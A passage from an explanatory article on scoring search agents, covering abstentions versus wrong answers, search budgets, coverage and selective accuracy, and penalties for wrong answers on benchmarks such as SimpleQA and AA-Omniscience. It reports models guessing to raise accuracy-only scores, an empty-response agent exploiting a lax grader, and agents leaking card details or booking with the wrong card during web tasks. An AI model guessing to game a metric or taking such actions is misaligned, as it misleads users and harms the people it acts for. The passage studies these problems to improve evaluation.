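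An agent that rarely abstains may still leave many questions unanswered. Chandradevan and colleagues sorted runs into four outcomes: correct, wrong, abstention and no answer. Subtracting the first three rates from 100% gives Sonnet 5.5 a no-answer rate of about 29% on Natural Questions and 22% on HotpotQA when the tool returned irrelevant passages. Haiku's no-answer rate on Natural Questions fell from 19% with irrelevant passages to 11% with the failure message, so some of its new abstentions replaced missing answers instead of wrong ones.

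In this experiment, the researchers knew which questions had no evidence. A real search tool would have to work that out and would sometimes be wrong. In one test, a language model judged the passages, and the tool reported failure if none passed. This raised Haiku's abstentions on unanswerable HotpotQA questions from 41% to 57%. But the tool also falsely reported failure at least once on 52% of the answerable questions, and Haiku's accuracy on those fell from 54% to 45%.

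### Budget reminders and "keep going" prompts

If agents stop because they don't track how many searches they have left, a reminder should help. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on commercial models in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. Without a reminder, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's limit from 30 to 100 searches on BrowseComp increased the average number it used only from 13.8 to 14.2. According to the researchers, it stopped because it had assessed its answer as good enough or its search as stuck.

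The Budget Tracker shows the agent how many searches and page visits it has used and how many remain. It also gives advice at the start on how to use them. With a limit of 100, it raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points across three models and three benchmarks.

The tracker may have improved the agent's use of searches more than its persistence. With a limit of 10 searches, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp from 10.3% to 12.8%, while the average number of searches rose from 7.9 to 8.5. The agent also opened about one page per question, up from 0.6. The tracker gave advice as well as a countdown, and the advice might account for some of the gain.

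Liu, Wang and colleagues also prompted the agent more directly to keep searching. Whenever it proposed an answer, the harness replied "Wait, you still have remaining tool budget" and asked it to explore different sources, until the agent had declined to use its tools five times in a row. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy improved at first and then levelled off. Adding the tracker improved it further.

Smaller models may respond to reminders differently. In the broken-tool experiments by Zhang, Wan and colleagues, stating the budget and the scoring rule helped Qwen2.5-7B, but the small models mostly responded by delaying their answers until the last action. A reminder can therefore reduce non-answers without making the agent better at deciding when to stop.

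Raising the limit matters much more when the old limit was cutting runs short. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions from a network of linked facts. The agent is told its budget and gets a warning after using about 80% of it. With a limit of 10 tool calls, it reached the limit before answering on its own on 62 of 148 questions in one set and 118 of 258 in a larger one. With a limit of 30, these numbers fell to 3 and 11. Accuracy rose sharply as the limit increased to 30, then levelled off. The agent needed only 11 to 13 turns on average, so it had little use for a higher limit.

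More searching also does little good if the queries keep returning the same material. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six agents on BrowseComp-Plus with the same harness and search tool. The number of searches did not explain their accuracy. Agents found useful evidence early or not at all, and later searches mostly returned repeated snippets. This doesn't prove that extra searches are useless, since agents may search more when they are struggling. But Yang and colleagues found that when repeated false claims had pushed evidence out of the top results, neither a larger budget nor forced extra searches were enough by themselves to recover it.

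In *DeepStress*, Rousseau and colleagues found that some agents changed their approach when they got irrelevant documents, putting exact phrases in quotation marks. SpiqaDR almost never did this, probably because it was trained with a search tool that matches meaning rather than exact words.

The choice of search engine can affect accuracy more than the search budget does. When Lee and colleagues replaced Perplexity's search engine with Exa's, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy fell by 12 percentage points, while doubling its search budget had changed accuracy by only one point. K-EXAONE gained three points from the same switch, so the better engine depends on the agent. If an agent keeps repeating its queries, a useful "keep going" prompt would have to ask for different queries as well as more of them.

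### Asking for an answer when searching ends

When an agent runs out of searches, the harness can instruct it to give a final answer without requiring a guess. After the eighth search, Chandradevan and colleagues told their agents to give a final answer immediately, but still allowed "unknown". Such an instruction can produce a readable response after the searches run out, but it can also fail completely, as it did when Nemotron returned blanks.

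A stricter harness would ask for the agent's best guess and disallow "unknown". Whether this helps depends on whether the agent could give a useful answer that it would otherwise withhold. A non-answer shows what the agent tends to do when it can choose whether to answer. It is not direct evidence of the agent's ability, which is what it can get right when conditions encourage it to answer.

In *From Crawled to Published*, Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-5-mini the same 100 HotpotQA and 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions with two different prompts, both without search. One prompt told it to answer only from the supplied context, which was empty, and the other told it to use its own knowledge.

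| Instruction | Correct on HotpotQA | Correct on BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the supplied context | 0% | 0% |
| Use your own knowledge | 67% | 0% |

The first prompt kept agents from showing much of what they knew on HotpotQA, but they apparently knew none of the answers on BrowseComp-Plus. The second prompt still allowed "I don't know", so requiring a guess might have raised the score a little.

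The same model did better on the BrowseComp-Plus questions when it could search the live web. One version had to search every time and was prompted to commit to a single, specific answer if a question was ambiguous. It still failed on 63 questions, and in 33 of those it gave no answer. For one question, whose answer was Kathryn Stack Morgan, it wrote that it "could not find a single person who satisfies all parts". In the other 30, it gave an answer that fit only some of the clues. When asked for a musician's birth name, for example, it gave the singer Amaarae's instead of the correct answer, Emmanuel Kwesi Danso Arthur Junior.

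The prompt also told the agent to use only what it found in the search results, so this wasn't a clean test of forced answers. Declining was reasonable under that instruction if the agent found nobody who fitted. Forcing the agent to search made little difference either, as it got about 38% right, compared with 39% when it could choose whether to search. Since the model had scored zero from memory, a guess in the 33 runs would have had to rely mostly on partial evidence from the web. It might occasionally have been right, but the 30 wrong answers show that partial matches can easily mislead the agent.

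### Can searching hide what a model already knows?

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) provides a possible example. Before introducing its own benchmark, the paper tested six large models on questions from BrowseComp-Plus under two conditions. In the first, the models had no search tool. In the second, they could search, but only a collection with every document that supported the answer removed. Each model made four attempts per question, and the score is the share of questions it got right at least once.

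MiniMax M2.5, a model with 230 billion parameters, scored 44.5% without search and 8.0% with the misleading search tool. Kimi K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%. The average for all six models fell from 26.1% to 6.2%.

One proposed explanation is that failed searches lead agents away from correct answers they already know. That may be true, since some of the remaining documents were chosen to look relevant and could have led the models to wrong answers. But the score treats abstentions and errors alike, so we can't tell from it which replaced the lost correct answers.

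The prompts also differed. Without search, the models had to commit to an answer and make their "best educated guess" when uncertain. The default search prompt instructed them to note uncertainty and avoid unsupported speculation. The harness sent a demand for an answer only if a model reached 250 steps or filled its context, so an agent that stopped earlier to say it had found nothing would not have received one. Some of the drop could therefore come from the difference in instructions.

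A better comparison would use the same instructions in both conditions and count wrong answers and abstentions separately. It could also ask each agent for its best guess after a failed search. If MiniMax then recovered most of its lost answers, searching would mainly have made it withhold them. If it still gave wrong answers, the misleading documents would be a more likely cause of the losses.

This matters less for small agents, which can answer almost none of these questions from memory. LiveBrowseComp's own 335 questions also remove most of the advantage that large models get from memory. Each depends on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built, and every model tested got less than 2% right from memory.

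Memory may also affect how long agents search. Many BrowseComp runs ended after only a few turns, possibly because the agent already had a likely answer and searched only to confirm it. Far fewer runs were this short on LiveBrowseComp. Human searchers solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions, so the new questions probably aren't much harder to search for.

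Agents can also fail to use evidence they have found. In the same study, after retrieving supporting evidence, four large models used it within the next three rounds in only 25 to 32% of cases. Forcing them to answer might recover some of what they missed, even on questions they couldn't answer from memory.

A few extra questions after each non-answer would help to separate these possibilities:

1. Ask for a best guess without further searching. A correct guess suggests that the agent could have answered, although it might just be lucky.
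2. Ask the same question in a fresh conversation without search, again requiring a guess. If the agent is right here too, it may have been relying on memory. If it was right only after searching, the retrieved evidence probably helped.
3. If both guesses are wrong, give the agent the supporting documents. A correct answer now points to a problem with finding or recognising the evidence. A wrong one suggests that the agent has trouble reading the documents or combining the facts.

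## Separating non-answers from wrong answers in a score

Anyone who runs an agent can ask it these follow-up questions, but readers of published results usually have only the totals. If the totals list wrong answers and non-answers separately, readers can still see how much each lowers the score.

### Accuracy as a product

Let c be the share of questions that an agent answers correctly, w the share it answers wrongly, and n the share that end in a non-answer of any kind. Every question ends in one of these ways, so

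c + w + n = 1

Accuracy is c. Coverage, the share of questions on which the agent commits to an answer, is c + w. Accuracy on attempted questions is c / (c + w). Multiplying coverage by accuracy on attempted questions gives accuracy:

c = (c + w) × c / (c + w)

An agent can therefore score badly because it answers few questions, because its answers are poor, or both. (If it answers nothing at all, accuracy on attempted questions has no value, since the formula would divide by zero.)

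In the DeepStress results for good documents, gpt-5-mini's scores at two effort levels come apart in this way:

| | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (c) | 81.0% | 63.2% |
| Wrong (w) | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Non-answer (n) | 7.0% | 33.0% |
| Coverage (c + w) | 93.0% | 67.0% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 87.1% | 94.3% |

Medium effort gets more questions right, leading by 17.8 points on accuracy. But when the agent does give an answer, it is more likely to be right at high effort, which leads by 7.2 points on attempted questions. The 7.2-point gap is about three times its standard error, so it's unlikely to be chance.

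### Splitting the 17.8 points

We can divide the accuracy gap into a part due to coverage and a part due to the quality of the answers:

gap = (difference in coverage × average accuracy on attempted questions) + (difference in accuracy on attempted questions × average coverage)

The averages here are over the two settings, 90.7% for accuracy on attempted questions and 80.0% for coverage. Taking medium effort minus high effort gives

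26.0 × 0.907 − 7.2 × 0.800 = 23.6 − 5.8 = 17.8

Lower coverage costs the high-effort setting 23.6 points, and better answers return 5.8.

We use averages to treat the two settings alike. If we instead multiplied the coverage difference by medium effort's accuracy on attempted questions, the loss from lower coverage would be 22.6 points. With high effort's accuracy, it would be 24.5. The choice makes little difference here, but it can matter a lot when two agents differ more.

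This calculation describes the observed scores and doesn't predict that high effort would gain 23.6 points if it answered as often as medium effort does. It would gain that much only if it did about as well on the extra questions as on the ones it already answers, and the extra questions may be harder. Coverage also depends on the harness, since nearly all of the high-effort non-answers were runs that reached the limit of 100 searches. Rousseau and colleagues found that high-effort models were still gaining from larger budgets after the other agents had levelled off, so the same model might have had much higher coverage with a limit of 200.

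### One easy answer scores 100%

Accuracy on attempted questions doesn't penalize an agent for saying it doesn't know, so an agent can raise its score by skipping hard questions. An agent that answers one easy question correctly and leaves the other 99 blank scores 100%.

Less extreme cases are harder to notice. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and two agents do as follows:

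| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Accuracy | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 48 right, 2 wrong | 30 right, 20 wrong | 78% | 78% |
| Agent B | 45 right, 5 wrong | 50 unanswered | 45% | 90% |

Agent A is better on the easy questions and also gets 30 of the hard ones right. Agent B's accuracy on attempted questions is still 12 points higher, because it skipped all the hard ones.

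Leaving non-answers out of the score can make an agent look more accurate by removing hard questions, even if the agent doesn't skip them deliberately. An agent that runs out of searches will tend to fail on the questions that need the most searching, and one with a limit on output length may fail to answer those that need the most reasoning.

Something like this may have happened in DeepStress, where half of the questions come from HotpotQA and half from the much harder BrowseComp-Plus. On average across the twelve systems, runs exhausted their budgets roughly twice as often on BrowseComp-Plus. The questions that gpt-5-mini answered at high effort therefore probably include a larger share from HotpotQA than those it answered at medium effort. Some of the 7.2-point lead at high effort could come from this larger share of easier questions.

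### If the agent had answered everything

We don't know how an agent would have done on the questions it left unanswered, but we can put limits on it. If all of those answers had been wrong, its accuracy would still be c. If all of them had been right, it would be c + n, which is the same as 1 − w. So, as long as its existing answers stay the same,

c ≤ accuracy with every question answered ≤ 1 − w

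For gpt-5-mini, the limits are 81.0% to 88.0% at medium effort and 63.2% to 96.2% at high effort. The second range contains the first, so we can't tell from these data which setting would score higher if both had to answer every question.

They do tell us what high effort would need. Suppose that both settings would get the same share q of their missing answers right. They would tie when

81.0 + 7.0q = 63.2 + 33.0q

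which gives q = 0.68. High effort would win if more than about 68% of the missing answers turned out right. That isn't absurd for a setting that gets 94% right when it does answer, but the unanswered questions are presumably harder. Forcing an answer at the end of each run would be the way to find out.

Sometimes the limits are enough to rank two agents. With good documents, the open agent ASearcher got 16.5% of questions right and 41.5% wrong, and it left out its answer tag on the other 42%. Even if every missing tag had hidden a correct answer, it would have reached only its upper limit of 58.5%, more than 20 points below gpt-5-mini at medium effort. The missing tags are a real fault, but they can't explain why ASearcher scored lower.

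The limits are always n apart, so they are not very informative for an agent that rarely answers. They also leave out sampling error, which adds a few points at each end with 400 runs. Finally, they depend on existing answers staying the same, but an agent that knows from the start that it must answer might search differently and change some of them.

### Questions that both agents attempted

Another approach is to compare two agents only on the questions both answered. In the example with easy and hard questions, this leaves the 50 easy ones, where Agent A scores 96% and Agent B scores 90%, so Agent B no longer benefits from skipping the hard half.

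Comparing agents only on the questions both answered has its own bias, because the more cautious agent determines which questions count. Suppose Agent C answers only when a page states the answer outright. It answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 38 right. Agent D answers all 100, usually by copying the first plausible snippet it finds. Copying works well on the 40 shared questions, and D gets 37 right. On the other 60, which the comparison leaves out, D gets 15 right and 45 wrong.

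The two agents score almost the same on the shared questions, at 95% and 92.5%. But this comparison leaves out the main reason to distrust D, its 45 wrong answers, and the main reason to use it, its 15 extra correct ones. It's a fair test of how the agents do on questions that C answers, but a poor guide to how they would do on the whole benchmark.

The set of shared questions also changes with each pair of agents. Comparing C with D may involve quite different questions from comparing D with a third agent, so the results can't necessarily be combined into a ranking.

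Totals aren't enough to compare a model's accuracy at two effort levels on the questions it answered at both. That requires the results for each question. In DeepStress, gpt-5-mini answered 372 of the 400 questions at medium effort and 268 at high effort, so it answered between 240 and 268 at both. Its 48 wrong answers at medium effort could all be among those shared questions, or none could be, so its medium-effort accuracy on them could be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

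### How benchmarks have recorded non-answers

Some benchmarks separated non-answers from errors well before the current search agents appeared. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024, grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. AssistantBench, a set of realistic, time-consuming web tasks from the same year, reports an "answer rate" and a "precision" as well as accuracy. The answer rate corresponds to coverage and the precision to accuracy on attempted questions, except that AssistantBench can give partial credit for an answer.

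In *BearCubs*, Song, Thai and colleagues (2025) also divided the non-answers into two types. Their benchmark has 111 questions that require an agent to find something on the live web, sometimes in a video or a game. They gave each response one of four labels: correct, wrong, "unknown" for responses with no concrete answer, and "none" for runs that reported "No answer found" or got stuck in a loop. The table uses their counts for four commercial agents from 2025, and the two percentages are calculated from them.

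| Agent | Correct | Wrong | Unknown | None | Coverage | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 13 | 95 | 2 | 1 | 97% | 12% |
| Anthropic Computer Use | 16 | 22 | 73 | 0 | 34% | 42% |
| Google Deep Research | 26 | 39 | 46 | 0 | 59% | 40% |
| OpenAI Operator | 26 | 43 | 13 | 29 | 62% | 38% |

Grok 3 DeepSearch and Anthropic's Computer Use have nearly the same accuracy, differing by only three correct answers, but Grok gave 95 wrong answers and Computer Use gave 22. Google Deep Research and OpenAI's Operator have the same accuracy and similar coverage, but their non-answers differ. Google's agent mostly expressed uncertainty, while Operator more often made no progress, typically after more than 14 minutes of a 15-minute limit. Users would probably find an expression of uncertainty much less annoying.

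The labels aren't perfect. One label covers both "No answer found", which is an abstention in the sense used here, and runs that looped until someone stopped them. Song and colleagues also didn't accept "I'm leaning towards" followed by the right answer as a concrete answer. A benchmark that adopts this rule will report lower coverage for agents that hedge, even if they search as well as agents that don't.

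Using four labels instead of two made the automatic judge only slightly less reliable. The researchers labelled the responses by hand, then tested the judge against their labels. It agreed with them on 98.2% of responses with four labels and 98.7% with only correct and incorrect.

### When the record itself is wrong

Even a benchmark with a category for non-answers can count some of them as answers. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents on nine benchmarks and used a language model to search many of the logs for problems. AssistantBench tells agents to return a blank if they can't find the information, but the harness told them to return some text and mark the task as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some agents therefore explained why they were abstaining, and the scorer treated the explanation as an answer.

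In the notation above, this moves a run from n to w. Coverage goes up and accuracy on attempted questions goes down, although the agent has behaved sensibly. Kapoor and colleagues also describe agents that hit a provider's cap on requests (its rate limit) and failed without reporting the error. The scoring software marked these runs as incorrect answers too, so someone comparing two models could mistake rate-limit failures for a lack of knowledge.

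AssistantBench also tells agents not to guess. This lowered the accuracy of some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, because they sometimes gave no answer when they had found enough information to answer correctly but weren't sure it was enough. Every agent receives this instruction as part of the questions, but some follow it more literally than others. Differences in coverage, the share of questions answered, may therefore reflect how literally an agent follows the instruction as much as what it can find.

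A non-answer can even earn credit. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a finding that an agent returning only empty responses scores 38% on τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, and beats GPT-4o. The grader checks whether the outcome matches the reference and ignores the steps the agent took. An empty response might therefore count towards n, w or c, depending on the benchmark.

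A score that separates n from w can still miss harmful actions. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that abstains from a task and to one that leaks a user's credit card details while attempting it. They found agents doing comparable things in practice, such as booking a flight with the wrong card. If an agent leaked the card details and then answered correctly, the run would count towards c. Harmful actions therefore need a separate column, whatever the answer was. This matters less for a search agent that can only read than for one that can fill in forms.

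### Ten per cent accuracy, eighty per cent precision

In *MuninAI* (October 2026), Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti report coverage and error rates for small models. They built a research assistant that a laboratory can run on its own computers and tested it on 199 questions about biology papers in its document collection. Each model answered the questions in four ways: from memory, with five retrieved abstracts pasted into the prompt, as an agent that could search and read the local collection, and as an agent that could also use the web.

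For gpt-oss-20b, the results were as follows. Some of the counts follow from the published percentages.

| | Correct | Wrong | Non-answer | Accuracy | Coverage | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 81 | 87 | 31 | 40.7% | 84.4% | 48.2% |
| Five abstracts in the prompt | 20 | 5 | 174 | 10.1% | 12.6% | 80.0% |
| Agent, local collection only | 96 | 20 | 83 | 48.2% | 58.3% | 82.8% |
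| Agent, local collection and web | 112 | 13 | 74 | 56.3% | 62.8% | 89.6% |

The five abstracts cut accuracy from 40.7% to 10.1% but raised accuracy on attempted questions from 48.2% to 80.0%. Either figure alone would be misleading, because the 80.0% is based on only 25 answers and the 10.1% is mostly due to 162 runs that ended with no final message. Divided as before, the 30.6-point drop consists of a 46.0-point loss from lower coverage and a 15.4-point gain from more accurate answers.

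We learn little about the model's knowledge from those runs. If it had answered every question, its accuracy could have been anywhere between 10.1% and 97.5% with the abstracts, and between 40.7% and 56.3% from memory.

Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy also fell with the abstracts, from 38.7% to 21.1%, but this was because it abstained on about half of the questions. It never returned a blank. Fischer and colleagues suggest that it treated the abstracts as the only permitted evidence and declined when they didn't contain the answer. A different prompt might help Qwen, while gpt-oss-20b first needs to produce a final message.

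In the third row, the agent with only the local collection gave 20 wrong answers, compared with 87 when answering from memory, while abstentions rose from 6 to 76. That is a large change for a scientist who acts on the answers. A table with only the accuracy column would suggest that the agent hardly helped, because accuracy rose by 7.5 points, which could be chance (p = 0.10).

Fischer and colleagues report the error rate among attempted questions, which researchers often call selective risk. When the agent built on Qwen3.8-27B had web access instead of answering from memory, its error rate fell from 59.7% to 5.4%, while its coverage fell only slightly, from 96.0% to 92.5%. With gpt-oss-20b, the error rate fell from 51.8% to 10.4%, but coverage dropped by more than 21 points.

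Coverage and accuracy are easy to mix up. Both Qwen agents have coverage of more than 92% and accuracy of about 87%, but at one point the paper describes the coverage figure as the share of questions they answered correctly.

The paper also counts blanks inconsistently. On the biology questions, a run with no final message lowers coverage. Another test asked about 100 papers that don't exist, where the right response is to decline. gpt-oss-20b's reported coverage on that test is 28%, but 20 of the 28 items counted as answered were blank. Counting them as the biology test does would reduce coverage to 8%. The paper explains where the 20 blanks came from, so readers can make the correction.

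The study also shows that comparing only questions answered in both conditions can leave a small sample. To compare how well the answers were supported by retrieved text, the researchers used questions that the model had answered both with the five abstracts and as an agent. This left all 199 questions for Qwen3.8-27B, because even an abstention contains text to check, but only 21 for gpt-oss-20b. The improvement was about the same size for both models, but for gpt-oss-20b it wasn't statistically significant with so few questions.

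### What a results table should report

The most useful addition to a results table is the number of wrong answers. Readers can use it with the number of questions and the number of correct answers to calculate coverage, accuracy on attempted questions and the limits. Most evaluators already have this information, since their scorer has to read each response.

The number of non-answers then needs dividing by cause. For gpt-5-mini in DeepStress, a table might look like this, with the counts worked out from the published percentages:

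| | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 400 | 400 |
| Correct | 324 | 253 |
| Wrong | 48 | 15 |
| Abstained | 20 | 4 |
| Reached the search limit | 8 | 128 |
| No readable answer | 0 | 0 |
| Coverage | 93% | 67% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 87% | 94% |
| Limits if every question had an answer | 81–88% | 63–96% |

A benchmark with sensitive questions would need another row for refusals. Crashes and rate-limit errors also need their own row unless the evaluators rerun those questions. It is harder to count how often the agent gives up too early, but the average number of searches in runs where it abstained would at least show whether it had tried.

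A reader also needs to know the conditions behind the numbers:

- the model, its reasoning effort and the harness
- the search budget, along with any limits on time or output length
- what the prompt said about guessing and abstaining, and whether the harness demanded an answer at the end
- how the scorer treated hedged answers, blanks and answers in the wrong format
- how many times each question was run, and how much the results varied

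Papers often don't report how much a score varies between runs, because repeated runs are expensive. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 and still had to rely on single runs for most of their results. Fischer and colleagues had the same model answer the same 199 questions from memory twice, a day apart, and its accuracy changed by 3.5 points. A lead of two or three points on a benchmark of that size may just be variation between runs.

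Evaluators should publish the outcome of every question, ideally with the agent's final text. A spreadsheet with one row per question is enough. Other researchers could then compare two agents on the questions both attempted, check whether the non-answers fall mostly on hard questions, and rescore hedged answers under a different rule without rerunning the agents.

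## Whether a non-answer should cost as much as a wrong answer

A results table can list wrong answers and non-answers separately, but anyone who ranks agents by a single score has to decide how much to penalize each, and ranking by accuracy penalizes them equally.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this encourages models to make things up. Their argument has four steps:

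1. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know".
2. A guess has some chance of being right, so on average it scores more than 0.
3. A model that is unsure therefore does better by guessing than by declining.
4. Developers train and choose models partly for their benchmark scores, so they end up with models that guess.

To check the first step, the researchers looked at ten popular benchmarks. Nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its guidelines suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair response containing false claims.

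If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, guessing a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while declining to answer earns nothing. A search agent has the same incentive to guess when all its searches have failed. The paper also appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

Agents that take actions have a similar incentive to guess. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe a database test in AgentBench, a collection of agent tasks. The test compares the final table with a reference, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that checked the number first.

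OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper, gives an example with two of the company's cheaper models. These are their results on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 46% | 24% |

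The older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had guessed on the questions it skipped, it would have needed to get only about 4% of them right to match o4-mini's accuracy.

The fourth step is harder to establish. Using right-or-wrong scoring as a training reward can sharply reduce abstention, as it did in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, distinguishes this from the effect of a leaderboard, which influences only which models developers release. Developers don't always follow the incentive to release more accurate models. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA.

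Several companies have taught models to decline more appropriately under the existing benchmarks, and Ravikumar considers this the strongest objection to changing them. The reply is that this progress is partial. For example, Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, though they compared only two pairs of models. So accuracy-only scoring rewards guessing, but we don't know how much of released models' guessing it explains.

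### Charging for wrong answers

The usual alternative is the rule that Yang and colleagues used as a training reward: a right answer earns 1 point, a non-answer earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. It can also score a benchmark. An answer with a chance p of being right earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, so, as before, it is worth giving only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% when λ = 1 and 90% when λ = 9. When λ = 1/3, it is 25%, so a blind guess among four options gains nothing on average. Some exams have used penalties like this, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

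A benchmark could instead give half a point for declining and nothing for a wrong answer. This rule has the same 50% threshold as λ = 1 and ranks agents in the same order. Ravikumar shows that any set of rewards for correct, declined and wrong answers can be reduced to a single threshold. The half-point rule's scores look more generous, because an agent that never answers gets 50% instead of the 0 it gets under the penalty rule.

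Over a whole benchmark, the score is c − λw, where c is the share of right answers and w the share of wrong ones. This table shows the score for three systems from DeepStress, using the results with good documents. The percentages in the header are the thresholds for answering.

| | λ = 0 (0%) | λ = 1 (50%) | λ = 2 (67%) | λ = 3 (75%) | λ = 9 (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini (medium effort) | 81.0 | 69.0 | 57.0 | 45.0 | −27.0 |
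| gpt-5-mini (high effort) | 63.2 | 59.4 | 55.6 | 51.8 | 29.0 |
| Search-R1 | 80.2 | 60.7 | 41.2 | 21.7 | −95.3 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

High effort scores higher than Search-R1 when λ is above about 1.1, and higher than medium effort when λ is above about 2.2. Medium effort scores higher than Search-R1 at every λ because it has more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

The extra questions that medium effort answers explain the second crossover. Per 100 questions, medium effort gives 26.0 more answers than high effort, with 17.8 more right and 8.2 more wrong, so about 68% of the extra answers are right. They are worth having unless the user needs to be more than 68% sure, which corresponds to λ = 2.2.

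With 400 runs per setting, the crossover of 2.2 is quite uncertain, and the true value could be anywhere from roughly 1 to 4. The crossover also depends on the search results. When every document was irrelevant, high effort overtook medium at λ = 0.4, because most of medium effort's extra answers were wrong.

High effort also wins without being cautious in the usual sense, since nearly all of its non-answers with good documents were runs that hit the search limit. Its runs cost almost four times as much as those at medium effort. The penalty rule treats answering "I don't know" after three searches and returning nothing after a hundred the same, which is fair to a user who only wants to avoid false information, but not to whoever pays for the searches.

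### Claude 3 Haiku passes GPT-4o

Ravikumar applied the same rule to eight models' published SimpleQA results from 2024. Six of them are shown here, with accuracy on attempted questions added:

| | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Accuracy on attempted questions | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 47% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 39% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
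| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 44% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 9% | −81.9 | −172.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | 23% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 21% | −14.5 | −34.1 |
| Never answers | 0% | 0% | 100% | – | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o ranks second of the eight models by accuracy, and Claude 3 Haiku ranks last. With λ = 1, Haiku moves ahead of GPT-4o, and with λ = 2, the two models that decline most often take the top two places. But a program that always returns "I don't know" scores higher than all eight models.

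Haiku ranks above GPT-4o because it gives a quarter as many answers. It is less accurate on the questions it attempts, at 21% compared with 39%. With λ = 1, each Haiku answer loses 0.59 points on average, and each GPT-4o answer loses 0.23. When every model's accuracy on attempted questions falls below the threshold, the ranking depends heavily on how many questions each model answers.

Ravikumar accepts that a leaderboard is useless for measuring ability if a model that never answers ranks first, and recommends publishing scores for a range of penalties. Readers could then see the penalty at which each model scores no better than one that never answers, which is λ = 0.89 for o1-preview, 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.26 for Haiku. These break-even points rank GPT-4o well above Haiku, as they should. However, they contain the same information as accuracy on attempted questions, so an agent can improve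 its break-even point by attempting only easy questions. Readers therefore also need the scores at several penalties.

The models' instructions also didn't mention the penalty. GPT-4o might have declined to answer more often if they had, so rescoring its existing answers doesn't show how well it could do under that rule.

### A leaderboard with a penalty

One well-known leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience*, already penalizes wrong answers but not declining to answer. It is run by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, and tests what models can recall about economically important subjects. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and a score of 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones, so the index is the penalty rule with λ = 1. According to Ravikumar, only three of the 36 models in the paper that introduced the index scored above 0.

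Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it doesn't get right:

hallucination rate = w / (w + n)

In early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 56% of questions right and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 55%, but their index scores were 16 and 33. These figures imply that the first model answered wrongly on about 90% of the questions it didn't get right, and the second on about 50%, an improvement that accuracy alone would not have shown.

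If a right answer gains a point, a wrong answer loses one and a non-answer scores 0, a small model can score above 0 only by declining often. At high effort, gpt-oss-20B got 15.5% of the questions right, so it would have to get fewer than 15.5% wrong and decline more than 69%.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced some of the questions, so newer scores aren't directly comparable with older ones. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate was 59%. In late October, Artificial Analysis had measured rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The tendency to guess therefore varies widely, even among the strongest models.

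Kalai and colleagues argue that extra tests for hallucination won't change much while the main leaderboards count only right answers. Artificial Analysis partly addresses this concern in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. The index combines nine evaluations and gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The smaller weight can still strongly discourage guessing. Suppose the 5% goes to 100% minus the hallucination rate, and a model gets half the questions right, a quarter wrong and declines the rest. One more guess then raises its overall score only if the guess has more than a two-thirds chance of being right, as it would with λ set to 2. Developers can also gain visibly by reducing guesses. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's rise in an earlier version of the ranking partly to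 fewer hallucinations.

### Credit that depends on the evidence

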